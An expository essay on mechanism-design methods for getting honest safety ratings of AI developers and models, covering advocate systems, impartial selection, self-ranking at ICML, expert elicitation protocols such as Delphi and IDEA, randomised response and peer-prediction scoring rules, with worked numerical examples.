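Two companies that expect to rate each other again can also agree to raise no objections. They may not need an agreement, because their interests can coincide. OpenAI and Anthropic compete over whose model is safer, but both could benefit if the public believed that AI in general was safe. A campaign group would be a better opponent on that question, though it would have much less access.

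*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, argues that when experts first have to find the evidence, it can be cheaper to pay two advocates for opposite sides than one neutral investigator. The following numbers illustrate the argument.

A regulator is deciding whether to tighten a developer's safeguards, relax them or leave them alone. Looking for reasons to tighten them costs $10,000 in effort and succeeds 40% of the time. Looking for reasons to relax them has the same cost and success rate. The regulator changes the safeguards only if the evidence is all on one side. It can't observe how much effort goes into the search, so it can base pay only on its own decision.

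A neutral investigator who gets a bonus whenever the safeguards change has little reason to do both searches. The first gives a 40% chance of a change, and the second raises this to only 48%, because new evidence may cancel out the old. The bonus has to be $125,000 to make those extra eight points worth $10,000 of effort, which costs the regulator $60,000 on average. Two advocates, each of whom earns a bonus only if their own side wins, don't have this problem. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $42,000 is enough, and the two together cost $20,000 on average.

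The savings disappear if the advocates collude. In the 16% of cases where both find evidence, the safeguards stay as they are and neither advocate is paid. If one of them hid their evidence, the other would collect $42,000 and could share the money. Advocates also have a reason to hide anything that hurts their own side, so the regulator has to rely on the opponent to find it. This is a serious weakness when the method is applied to AI, because evidence of danger may be in logs that only the developer can read.

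### Rules that protect raters from their own interests

In the Art Exhibition Game, some reviewers marked down competitors because it helped them win. One remedy is an impartial rule, under which nobody's report can affect their own chance of winning. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) credits Alon and colleagues (2011) and Holzman and Moulin (2013) with independently introducing the problem of impartial selection.

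Suppose nine developers want to choose the safest among themselves. They could draw lots to split into four voters and five candidates. No voter can win, so none gains a prize by lying. But the safest developer may be among the voters, and the rule never uses the candidates' knowledge of one another.

Better rules waste less, but none is perfect. Two developers may each vote for the other or abstain. If both vote, at least one of them, B, has at most a 50% chance of winning. Under an impartial rule, B's own vote can't change B's chances. So if B abstains, B still has at most a 50% chance, even though B is now the only one who has received a vote.

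Holzman and Moulin proved a more general result for groups in which each member names one other. Every impartial selection rule that doesn't use chance must sometimes choose somebody with no votes or pass over somebody whom everyone else named, as *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) explains.

Rules that use chance do better. Bousquet and colleagues describe one that puts the members in random order and selects a winner who has, on average, at least half as many votes as the most popular candidate. They also proved that an impartial rule can come as close to perfect as one likes if the most popular candidate has enough votes. Conferences with thousands of authors might meet this condition, but the few companies that build the strongest AI models probably wouldn't.

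It is also easier to be impartial if the number of winners can vary. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* points out that a rule avoids many of the bad outcomes if it can leave the prize unassigned or award more prizes than planned. Safety ratings don't need a winner at all. If each developer's grade is the average of the grades the others give it on a fixed scale, its own report doesn't affect its grade.

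However, an impartial rule removes only the benefits that come from the rule itself. A developer that gives its competitor an F won't improve its own grade, but it may still win the competitor's customers. The survey also found that favouritism towards friends and family is common, while most of the theory assumes that people care only about their own success.

Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari proposed a different approach for allocating telescope time. Each applicant ranks several rival applications, and an applicant whose ranking is close to the consensus moves up. The US National Science Foundation piloted a version with grant applicants in 2013. Applicants' rankings affect their own results, so the rule isn't impartial. This is deliberate, because it means that applicants who mark down a strong rival hurt their own chances. But the rule also discourages independent judgement, because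 an applicant who alone notices a fatal flaw does better by ranking the proposal where the others are likely to put it. That would be a bad incentive in safety work, where only one rater may have seen the crucial evidence.

### Asking owners to rank their own work

In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, the statistician Weijie Su (2021) draws on people's knowledge of their own work, asking for the part they have least reason to distort. He designed the isotonic mechanism for machine learning conferences, where reviewers' scores are noisy and many authors submit several papers. Each author ranks their own papers from best to worst. The conference then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, to make them fit the ranking.

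If an author ranks three papers A, B, C from best to worst and the reviewers give them 6, 7 and 5, the scores of A and B contradict the ranking. The mechanism replaces both with their average, so the adjusted scores are 6.5, 6.5 and 5. If the author had ranked them B, A, C, the scores would have stayed the same.

A false ranking can't raise an author's total score, because the mechanism only averages scores. Suppose reviewers correctly score two papers at 8 and 4. An honest ranking leaves both scores unchanged, while a false one changes both to 6. The author therefore loses by lying if an extra point is worth more on a good paper than on a poor one, for example because only the best papers win prizes.

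Su proved that honesty is the best strategy under three assumptions. The author knows the true order of the papers, the reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, and the author's payoff is a sum over papers in which each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. The last assumption is the least plausible. If a conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, an author who has two papers and cares only about acceptance can get both accepted by lying when honesty would get only one accepted. Su acknowledged this problem, and *Eliciting Honest Information from Authors Using Sequential Review* proposes reviewing an author's papers one at a time in the order of the ranking, with each review depending on the scores of the earlier papers. That scheme requires only that authors prefer to have better papers accepted.

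The mechanism can't be extended to ask for exact grades. Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proved that for owners to answer honestly whenever his assumptions hold, the question must ask them to compare their own items. An owner with a single item has nothing to compare, so no useful question can guarantee an honest answer. Under this mechanism, an interested party can credibly rank its items but, as with cheap talk, can't credibly report a precise level.

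### What happened at a machine learning conference

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tried the mechanism at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. For each paper they picked one reviewer's score at random, adjusted it to fit the authors' rankings, and checked how well it predicted the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the average squared error by 19% to 23%, from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. The true improvement is probably larger, because part of the remaining error comes from noise in the scores they were predicting.

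Authors' rankings of their own papers were useful even though they matched the reviews only loosely. Reviewers gave top-ranked papers an average of 4.80 out of 10 and bottom-ranked papers 4.50, and in 42% of cases the bottom paper scored at least as high as the top one. But the authors may have known something the reviewers missed. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) reports that top-ranked papers received twice as many citations over the next 16 months as bottom-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' first choice. Authors may also have promoted their favourites more, which would explain some of the difference.

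The organisers had told authors that their rankings wouldn't affect decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that authors are honest when they have something to gain. Only 59% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it could affect decisions. 30% of authors completed the survey, and those with many papers were less likely to provide rankings.

Authors could manipulate the mechanism. A professor may rank a student's paper too highly to help the student find a job. An author can also submit a worthless paper and rank it last. If reviewers happen to give it a 6 and the author's real paper a 5, both scores become 5.5. This trick can never lower the real paper's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, concede to their critics that authors may learn such tricks over several years.

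For its 2026 conference, ICML therefore used the rankings only to decide which reviews to check again. The people overseeing the reviews learned how strongly an author's ranking conflicted with the scores, but not in which direction. The conference combined co-authors' rankings by averaging the adjusted scores, the method that had reduced errors most in 2023. Su and colleagues had pointed out that this method doesn't generally guarantee honesty, so Su's theorem doesn't fully cover the system the conference adopted.

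Su has a stake in the mechanism too. He invented it, helped evaluate it, and introduced it at the 2026 conference, where he was integrity chair. He and his colleagues planned to report later that year on an experiment at the conference in which the rankings had consequences.

### Could AI developers rank their own models?

Su's examples are papers, footballers and used cars, so applying his mechanism to AI developers is an extrapolation. A developer could rank its models by how well they resist misuse, and an evaluator could adjust its scores to fit that ranking. But developers often face pass-or-fail decisions, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and Su's guarantee fails in such cases. The mechanism also leaves the average of a developer's scores unchanged, so if the evaluator's tests overrate all the developer's models by 10 points, even an honest ranking won't reduce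 that bias.

An evaluator could still use a ranking to decide where to look, as ICML did. For example, it could ask the developer's staff to rank the company's safety claims by how confident they are in each, then start with the claims they are least confident in. A developer that wanted to keep its weakest claim from being checked would rank it at the top, so the evaluator would also have to check a few of the other claims at random.

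Developers already make some comparisons of this kind without any mechanism. Anthropic said the risk of misalignment was higher for Mythos Preview than for its earlier models, and that comparison is easier to interpret than the label it gave the risk, "very low".

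## How should the questions be asked?

Anthropic labels the risk of misalignment from Mythos Preview "very low", which may mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another. Raters who choose the same label can therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand. No method of averaging can fix this, because the ratings don't record the probability each rater had in mind.

### Writing the question

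Anthropic's staff had different ideas of what would make Claude Opus 4.6 a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. The company could have asked about something observable: if it drew 20 tasks at random from last quarter's junior research work, would the model complete at least 15 well enough to satisfy a reviewer who didn't know who had done them? That question leaves out parts of the job, such as working with colleagues, but all the raters would be answering the same question, and the company could later find out who was right.

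People misread even carefully worded questions. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, but two questions were still ambiguous. Another question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would see, on average, in a two-minute search. The true figure was 0.14, but one participant answered 60 before noticing the mistake and changing the answer to 0.6.

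The answer scale should allow precise answers near 0% and 100%. METR wanted Anthropic's staff to be able to give any percentage, but for catastrophic risks even whole percentages are too coarse, because 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both round to zero. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends asking for frequencies ("how many times in 1,000?") and checking that related answers are consistent. For example, an employee who gives a model a 10% chance of crossing a threshold within a year shouldn't give it a 20% chance of crossing it within three months.

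People also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Hemming and colleagues therefore asked participants for a low value, a high value, a best guess, and how confident they were that the truth lay between the low and high values. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose the confidence level themselves. Hemming and colleagues then rescaled every range to 80% confidence. If an evaluator expects a model to succeed at 20% of hacking tasks and is 60% sure that the figure is between 10% and 40%, rescaling multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7% to 47%.

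Neutral wording is meant to avoid suggesting an answer. Rowe and Wright advise balanced questions with short definitions and no emotive or irrelevant material. Even accurate background information can bias answers towards it, so the reef study gave past data only where they were public and the question was unclear without them. A developer can test its wording by asking a random half of its staff whether a model has crossed a threshold and the other half whether it is still below it. But with eight people in each half, the answers to the two versions would have to differ by about 45 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

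Readers also need to know what each rater has seen. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a survey of three neurologists conducted before a medical trial. Each rated their own knowledge of several topics from 1 to 5, and the paper discloses that two of them had helped write the trial's grant application.

Self-ratings may not be a reliable guide to accuracy. In the reef study, neither self-rated expertise nor years of experience predicted who would be accurate. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that a group's combined self-rating on a question did help predict how accurate the group's answer would be. Both results can hold because people may know which questions they find hard without knowing how they compare with others. A survey about an AI model should therefore ask for facts, such as how many hours someone has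 used the model, which version they used, with what tools, and whether they have read the incident logs. These facts may not predict accuracy either, but they show what evidence an answer is based on.

A "cannot judge" option keeps uninformed guesses out of the average. In an experiment described by Rowe and Wright, panels of computing staff and naval personnel revised their estimates over several rounds, becoming more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on others. But a rater with a stake in the result could choose "cannot judge" to avoid giving an unwelcome answer, so the results should include how many people chose it. Ten employees who answer no and six who choose "cannot judge" are much weaker evidence than 16 who answer no.

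Finally, raters should write down their reasons before they hear anyone else's. Otherwise, they may adopt the most confident person's arguments, and a misreading like the one about the starfish is harder to spot.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives raters a reason to answer honestly, which a careful question alone doesn't. It is a payment formula under which a rater expects to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

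Suppose an employee believes there is a 20% chance that outsiders will break a model's safeguards within three months of its release.

| Reported probability | Score if they do | Score if they don't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a squared penalty, an evaluator gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, whatever that is. Some other sensible-looking formulas would reward a false report. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between her report and the outcome, and she believed the risk was 20%, her expected penalty would be 0.32 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for reporting zero, so she would do better to report no risk.

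The formula can't produce a score until someone observes the outcome. We can observe whether outsiders break the safeguards within three months, but nobody can ever observe whether the risk of catastrophe was "very low". So a developer can at best ask about observable events that bear on the larger risk.

The reward may also be too small to matter. If the company pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score, the employee who reports 5% instead of 20% expects to lose $22.50, which is trivial next to a large gain on her shares. The incentive nearly vanishes for rare events. Someone who believes a risk is 1% but reports 0.1% expects to lose about eight cents.

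### Delphi

Structured procedures are meant to improve the answers by letting raters learn from one another without the pressure of a meeting. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the oldest well-known one, Delphi, in the 1950s. It usually has four steps.

1. A facilitator sends the experts a questionnaire, and each answers privately.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, without names and ideally with reasons.
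3. The experts answer again and can change their minds without losing face.
4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers settle, usually after two or three rounds, and takes the mean or median of the last round.

Dalkey tested the Delphi method at RAND in 1968 with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. In ten experiments, groups of 11 to 30 students answered about 350 factual questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the groups' answers more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. Rowe and Wright counted later studies and found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and equally well in one. Delphi groups also did better than simple averages of answers from people who never interacted in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two.

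Experts nearly always agree more after revising their answers, but this is little evidence that the answers have become more accurate. Suppose five experts put a risk at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each then moves halfway towards the median. The new answers are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The experts now disagree half as much, but the median is still 30%, so if the true risk is 60%, the median is still 30 percentage points too low.

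The second round may also help for reasons unrelated to the other experts. In two studies that Rowe and Wright cite, people who answered again without any feedback did as well as the Delphi groups or better. Most such experiments gave participants only an average, so they could see where the majority stood but not why.

Rowe and Wright had earlier compared three versions of the second round, in which participants saw the group's average, other people's reasons, or nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least but improved most. This is the best evidence for making raters write down their reasons, though it comes from the two researchers who recommend it.

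More rounds of questions don't always improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright cite one experiment in which accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and another in which it rose until the fourth. Participants also drop out with each round, and nobody knows whether those who leave are careless or just busy.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant of Delphi with a discussion in the middle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use it to estimate risks from AI.

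1. **Investigate.** Each expert gets the same model of how a harm could come about, along with information on what AI systems can do. Working alone, they estimate each quantity in the model and give written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers show the experts the first estimates, combined as medians, and lead a discussion of the results and the reasons.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and gives a second estimate.
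4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically and invite comments on the result.

The discussion is supposed to expose misunderstandings and missing evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to identify emerging issues in biotechnology and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure wouldn't distort them.

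The reef study is a good test of IDEA because the researchers could check 13 of the 14 predictions against later measurements. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which discussed the questions by email for ten days. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. A typical participant improved on about two thirds of the guesses they changed.

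The groups gained less. When a group's average changed, it typically moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time. But changes toward the truth were larger than changes away from it, so six of the eight groups became somewhat more accurate. Their 80% ranges also became more realistic, containing the truth 77% of the time instead of 69%.

Simple averaging reduced error more than the second round did. On the study's measure of error, the median participant scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group scored about 0.03. The second round reduced the groups' error only to 0.027. Averaging the answers of all 58 people was no more accurate than averaging those of a typical group of five to nine.

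Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from participants simply reconsidering their answers. They saw little sign of groupthink, since participants typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses. But these participants had no obvious stake in the number of starfish, whereas employees discussing their own company's model might learn from one another which answer is welcome.

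The developers of IDEA argue in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that journals should run peer review in a similar way. They cite evidence that IDEA groups can predict which scientific findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. The developers have an interest in the protocol's success, but anyone can check those predictions, unlike most estimates of AI risk.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

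The largest recent example on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study run between September and November 2025. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

The researchers found experts through their own database, recommendations from participants, a public form where people could nominate themselves, and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The researchers could track the response rate only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (about 20%) completed the survey.

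Each expert rated only the risks they chose as ones they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies do nothing new and once assuming "pragmatic" countermeasures. This scale lets an expert say that a risk is probably minor but has a 3% chance of being catastrophic, which a single grade would not show.

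On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With countermeasures, that figure fell to about 12%, but the experts may have imagined very different measures, because the researchers described the countermeasures only briefly to avoid anchoring the experts' answers.

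The definition of a catastrophe was concrete, but it combined very different harms. More than a million deaths qualified, and so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Treating these thresholds as equivalent implies that a life is worth $100,000. A risk could therefore pass the 10% mark mainly because experts expected it to cause large financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They had also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

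After each round, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, with summaries above them. An AI model wrote at least some of these summaries. The paper's example summary, about AI pursuing its own goals, begins with the worried experts and ends with the sceptics. This is a small framing effect, which the facilitator could remove by varying the order. The experts were also able to read the full comments.

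The study's main text doesn't report how far opinions moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much the feedback mattered. The survey form also came filled in with each person's earlier answers. This saved time, but people might have kept some answers partly because that was easier than rethinking them.

Letting experts choose their subjects is sensible, given the evidence that panels do badly outside their own field. But people may study a risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, in earlier research, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Comparisons between risks are also less reliable because a different set of people rated each one, as with the domains of the AI Safety Index.

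One result suggests that specialists don't always exaggerate the importance of their own subject. People's overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only 20th in severity as rated by those who claimed expertise in it. This is weak evidence because the two questions differ.

Most of the experts worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. The panel therefore had little financial stake in a low rating, but little access to unreleased models and internal incidents. Saeri and colleagues report that the estimates agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is a weak check, because a true risk of 2% would also pass it.

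### Employees who fear giving the wrong answer

Employees have the access that most of this panel lacked, but they can face worse consequences for answering honestly. Anthropic evidently knew who had given the worrying answers about Opus 4.6, because it contacted those five people. In such a survey, an employee may say what she thinks her manager wants to hear even if nobody has threatened her.

Removing names may not keep people anonymous in a small group. If the survey records everyone's job and hours of use, "infrastructure engineer, 300 hours" could identify one of 16 people. An outside organisation can solve much of this problem by running the survey, keeping the individual answers, and publishing only totals and broad bands of experience. It could also give participants code names and question all of them again about confusing answers, without telling the company who said what. Employees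 would have to trust it to refuse the company's requests for the data, which is harder if the company pays it.

Randomised response protects people even from whoever runs the survey. Suppose 400 employees answer the question "Do you think there is more than a 10% chance that this model has crossed the threshold?" Each privately flips a coin, then answers truthfully if it lands heads and says yes regardless of their belief if it lands tails.

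If 240 people say yes, about 200 of them say it because of the coin. The other 40 are a fifth of the roughly 200 who answered truthfully, so an estimated 20% of the staff believe it. In general, if a share *y* says yes, the estimate is 2*y* − 1. A manager who sees one employee's yes can't tell what that employee thinks, and in this example the odds are two to one that the employee's honest answer would have been no.

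The coin adds a lot of noise. If the true share is 20%, randomised response needs six times as many people to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 400 employees, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 16 employees, it is 48 points, and there is a 14% chance that fewer than half say yes, which would make the estimate negative.

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a count. A random half of the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week", and report how many are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20% of the staff agree with the sensitive statement. The staff don't need to flip a coin, but the harmless statements add even more noise than the coin does. The figures below assume that each harmless statement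 is true of half the staff, independently of the others.

| Method, if the true share is 20% | Margin of error with 400 people | With 16 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, everyone honest | ±4 points | ±20 points |
| Randomised response | ±10 points | ±48 points |
| List experiment | ±20 points | Over ±100 points |

Randomised response is noisier than a direct question, but it can still be more accurate if people lie. Suppose the true figure is 20%, but half of those who should say yes are afraid to, so a direct question finds 10% on average. With 400 people, the typical error is about 10 points for the direct question and 5 for randomised response. With 16 people, it is about 12 points for the direct question and 24 for randomised response. The errors are equal at about 87 people, so randomised response is worth considering for a survey of several hundred staff but would make a survey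 of 16 less accurate.

Both methods also depend on people following the instructions. In the coin example, 40% of all participants would honestly say no but have to say yes because they got tails. If a quarter of them say no anyway, perhaps because they don't want anyone to think they are worried, the share of yes answers falls from 60% to 50%, and the estimate falls from 20% to zero. In a list experiment, anyone who reports that all five statements are true reveals their answer to the sensitive one.

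Neither method lets anyone ask a worried employee what she has seen. Both work best with yes-or-no questions, so they lose the detail of a full probability scale. With 16 people, confidential interviews by an outsider would protect employees less strictly, but they could record both percentages and reasons.

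## Can honest ratings be rewarded when no one knows the right answer?

A proper scoring rule can reward a rater only after someone has observed the outcome, which never happens for most safety ratings. Peer prediction methods use another rater's report in place of the outcome. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced the approach in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with product reviews and academic refereeing in mind.

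### Predicting what a peer will say

An AI system is safe with probability 0.7. Two raters examine it separately, and each sees either a good sign or a bad one. The chance of a good sign is 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it isn't, so each rater has a 0.65 chance of seeing one.

A good sign raises the probability that the system is safe to 0.56/0.65, or about 0.86. The chance that the peer also saw a good sign is then 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.3, or about 0.73. After a bad sign, the probability of safety falls to 0.4, and the chance that the peer saw a good sign is 0.5.

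Paying raters a fixed sum for agreeing doesn't work. A rater who saw a bad sign gains nothing by saying so, because her peer is just as likely to say "good" as "bad". If the initial probability that the system was safe had been 0.8, she would expect her peer to say "good" 57% of the time, and would earn more by lying.

Miller and colleagues instead pay her for how well her report predicts her peer's. She only has to say "good" or "bad". The organiser turns her answer into a probability that the peer will say "good" (0.73 or 0.5) and applies a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what the peer actually says. These are her expected scores if the peer is honest:

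| She saw | She says "good" | She says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| A good sign | −0.58 | −0.69 |
| A bad sign | −0.81 | −0.69 |

In both rows, the evaluator does best by being honest if her peer is honest. The organiser can multiply the scores by any dollar amount and add a constant so that no evaluator has to pay.

The method assumes at least three raters, who care only about their average payment. It also assumes that they all start from the same probabilities and that the organiser knows them. In the example, a rater who starts with a 0.9 probability that the system is safe would still see a 66% chance of a good report from her peer after seeing a bad sign herself. Her expected payment would be −0.65 for saying "good" and −0.69 for saying "bad", so she would lie even without a stake. Employees who trust their company's models may well start from a higher probability than outsiders do.

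### Collusion and outside stakes

Raters can score higher by ignoring the evidence. If both always say "good", each scores ln 0.73, or −0.31, while honest raters average −0.62. Neither gains by switching to "bad", which would score only −0.69 against a peer who always says "good".

A stake in the rating also makes honesty more expensive to reward. Reporting "good" after seeing a bad sign lowers a rater's score by about 0.12 points. If a good report is worth $10,000 to her, the organiser has to pay about $83,500 per point to make honesty worthwhile. The lowest possible score is −1.31, so the organiser must also add about $110,000 to keep her from ever owing money. An honest rater then earns about $58,000 on average. Paying more per point also makes collusion more attractive. At this rate, two raters who always say "good" each earn about $25,700 more than honest ones, before counting their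 stakes.

The logarithmic rule is expensive here. The organiser could instead pay each rater $33,000 when both say "bad", $12,500 when both say "good", and nothing otherwise. For any stake up to $10,000, a rater then does best by being honest if the other rater is honest, and the average cost is about $11,700 per rater. Both raters would still earn more by always saying "good" than by being honest. The cost also grows in proportion to the stake, so one honest answer from an employee whose shares would gain $200,000 would cost about $234,000.

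Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, state that peer prediction assumes raters care what they report only because it affects their payment. This excludes, in their example, a reviewer who wants to drive business to a restaurant. An AI developer's employee or rival has a similar interest in how the developer's system is rated.

### Comparing answers across several systems

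In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh devised a scoring rule that doesn't reward raters for colluding on a single answer. Each rater evaluates several systems. She gains a point if she and another rater agree about one system, and loses a point if her report on a second system matches the other rater's report on a third. She therefore earns nothing for agreement that would occur anyway.

In the example, honest raters agree about the same system 65% of the time and about different systems 54.5% of the time, so they average 0.105 points. Raters who always say "good" agree every time in both comparisons and earn zero.

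This rule also works better when raters have stakes. After a bad sign, a rater who says "bad" matches the peer 50% of the time on the same system and 35% on another, for a net score of 0.15. Saying "good" scores −0.15, so lying loses 0.3 points, and paying about $33,300 per point offsets a $10,000 stake. At that rate, honest raters earn $3,500 per system from the rule and $6,500 from their stakes. Raters who always say "good" earn the same total, $10,000, all from their stakes. At any higher rate, the group as a whole also earns more by being honest.

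However, the systems have to be similar but independent, so that knowing whether one is safe doesn't help predict whether another is. Successive models from one company don't meet this condition. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) explains that Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee also covers only yes-or-no reports and requires any two raters' evidence to be positively correlated.

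Grades are harder, because a rater who thinks a company deserves a B should expect more A's from her peers as well as more B's. The obvious way to extend the rule to grades works only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades students gave one another on a large online teaching platform didn't meet this condition. Their alternative, correlated agreement, counts any two grades as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Honesty then earns at least as much on average as any other strategy, and more than any strategy that ignores the evidence.

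Correlated agreement works with two raters and three tasks, or two tasks in the version that *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes. The organiser has to know which grades are correlated between raters, or estimate this from many tasks. If grades A and B are correlated with exactly the same grades, a rater can report one in place of the other without losing any reward.

### Asking raters what others will say

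The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, needs only one question, but it asks each rater for an answer and a forecast of how everyone else will answer. It gives a high score to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The formula for this part of the score is

ln(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

with a geometric mean for the average. A second part rewards accurate forecasts.

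Suppose that when an AI system is unsafe, about 70% of a very large group of raters see a bad sign and say "bad". Those who see one predict that 50% will say "bad", and the others predict 27%, for a geometric average of 42%. An answer's score is the log of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so "bad" scores ln(0.70/0.42), or +0.52, and "good" scores −0.62. If the system is safe, "bad" scores −0.42 and "good" scores +0.17. A rater who sees a bad sign thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is unsafe, so she expects +0.14 for an honest answer and −0.31 for a false one. Comparing actual with predicted answers can also identify a "surprisingly popular" answer, one that is more common than raters predicted.

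Prelec's method doesn't require the organiser to know the raters' starting probabilities, but the raters must all share them. Its guarantee also requires an infinite number of raters, according to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). A later "robust" version for yes-or-no questions works with as few as three raters. It takes one peer's forecast of how likely a "good" answer is, then raises it if the rater says "good" and lowers it if she says "bad". It pays her according to how well the adjusted forecast predicts a third rater's answer.

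### Bonuses, thresholds and rankings

Under all these methods, honesty gives raters the highest average score, but they may care about something else, such as scoring high enough to win a bonus or keep a contract. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can favor dishonesty. One existing method, the peer truth serum, gives more points for agreeing on a rare answer. In the running example, it gives 1/0.35 points for matching on "bad" and 1/0.65 for matching on "good". An honest rater gets the top score 17.5% of the time, but one who always says "bad" gets it 35% of the time. Always saying "bad" lowers a rater's average score, but it is the better strategy if she needs the top score.

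Zhang and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, called stochastic dominance, under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. The organiser can provide this by turning each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a rater can improve only her chance of winning. But a diligent rater can then easily lose to a lazy one by luck. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each reduces the role of luck.

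They also propose enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many of a rater's answers count as "good". If the number is five out of ten and she says "good" eight times, the organiser changes three of those answers, chosen at random, to "bad", so she gains nothing by overusing the popular answer. In their tests with yes-or-no questions, enforced agreement usually responded more reliably to raters' effort than other methods with the same guarantee. With more than two possible answers, it still makes honesty best on average but loses the stronger guarantee.

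Another difficulty is that raters' opinions are more detailed than "good" or "bad". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models raters who each form a precise opinion and are asked to report "high" if it is above a cut-off that the organiser announces, and "low" otherwise. If raters earn money just for agreeing, those slightly above a high cut-off expect their peers to be below it, so they report "low". This raises the effective cut-off, and raters slightly above the new one then have the same incentive, until everybody reports "low". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents that collapse, but in many cases it supports only one cut-off, which the organiser can't choose. If a developer used such a rule to judge whether an AI system had crossed a capability threshold, raters might end up applying a different threshold from the one in the developer's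 policy. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for low, medium or high and converting the answers to two categories afterwards, which gives the organiser more possible cut-offs.

Rankings avoid some of these problems. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying raters for each pair they put in the same order as a peer. If one rater ranks four systems A, B, C, D and the other ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs. Honest ranking is stochastically dominant, meaning that if the peer is honest, no other strategy gives a rater a better chance of reaching any given payment. This holds even though raters know much more about the systems than a ranking can express and may differ in accuracy. In tests on simulated data and on people's sushi preferences, the payments also tracked the quality of the rankings more closely than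 payments from the other methods did.

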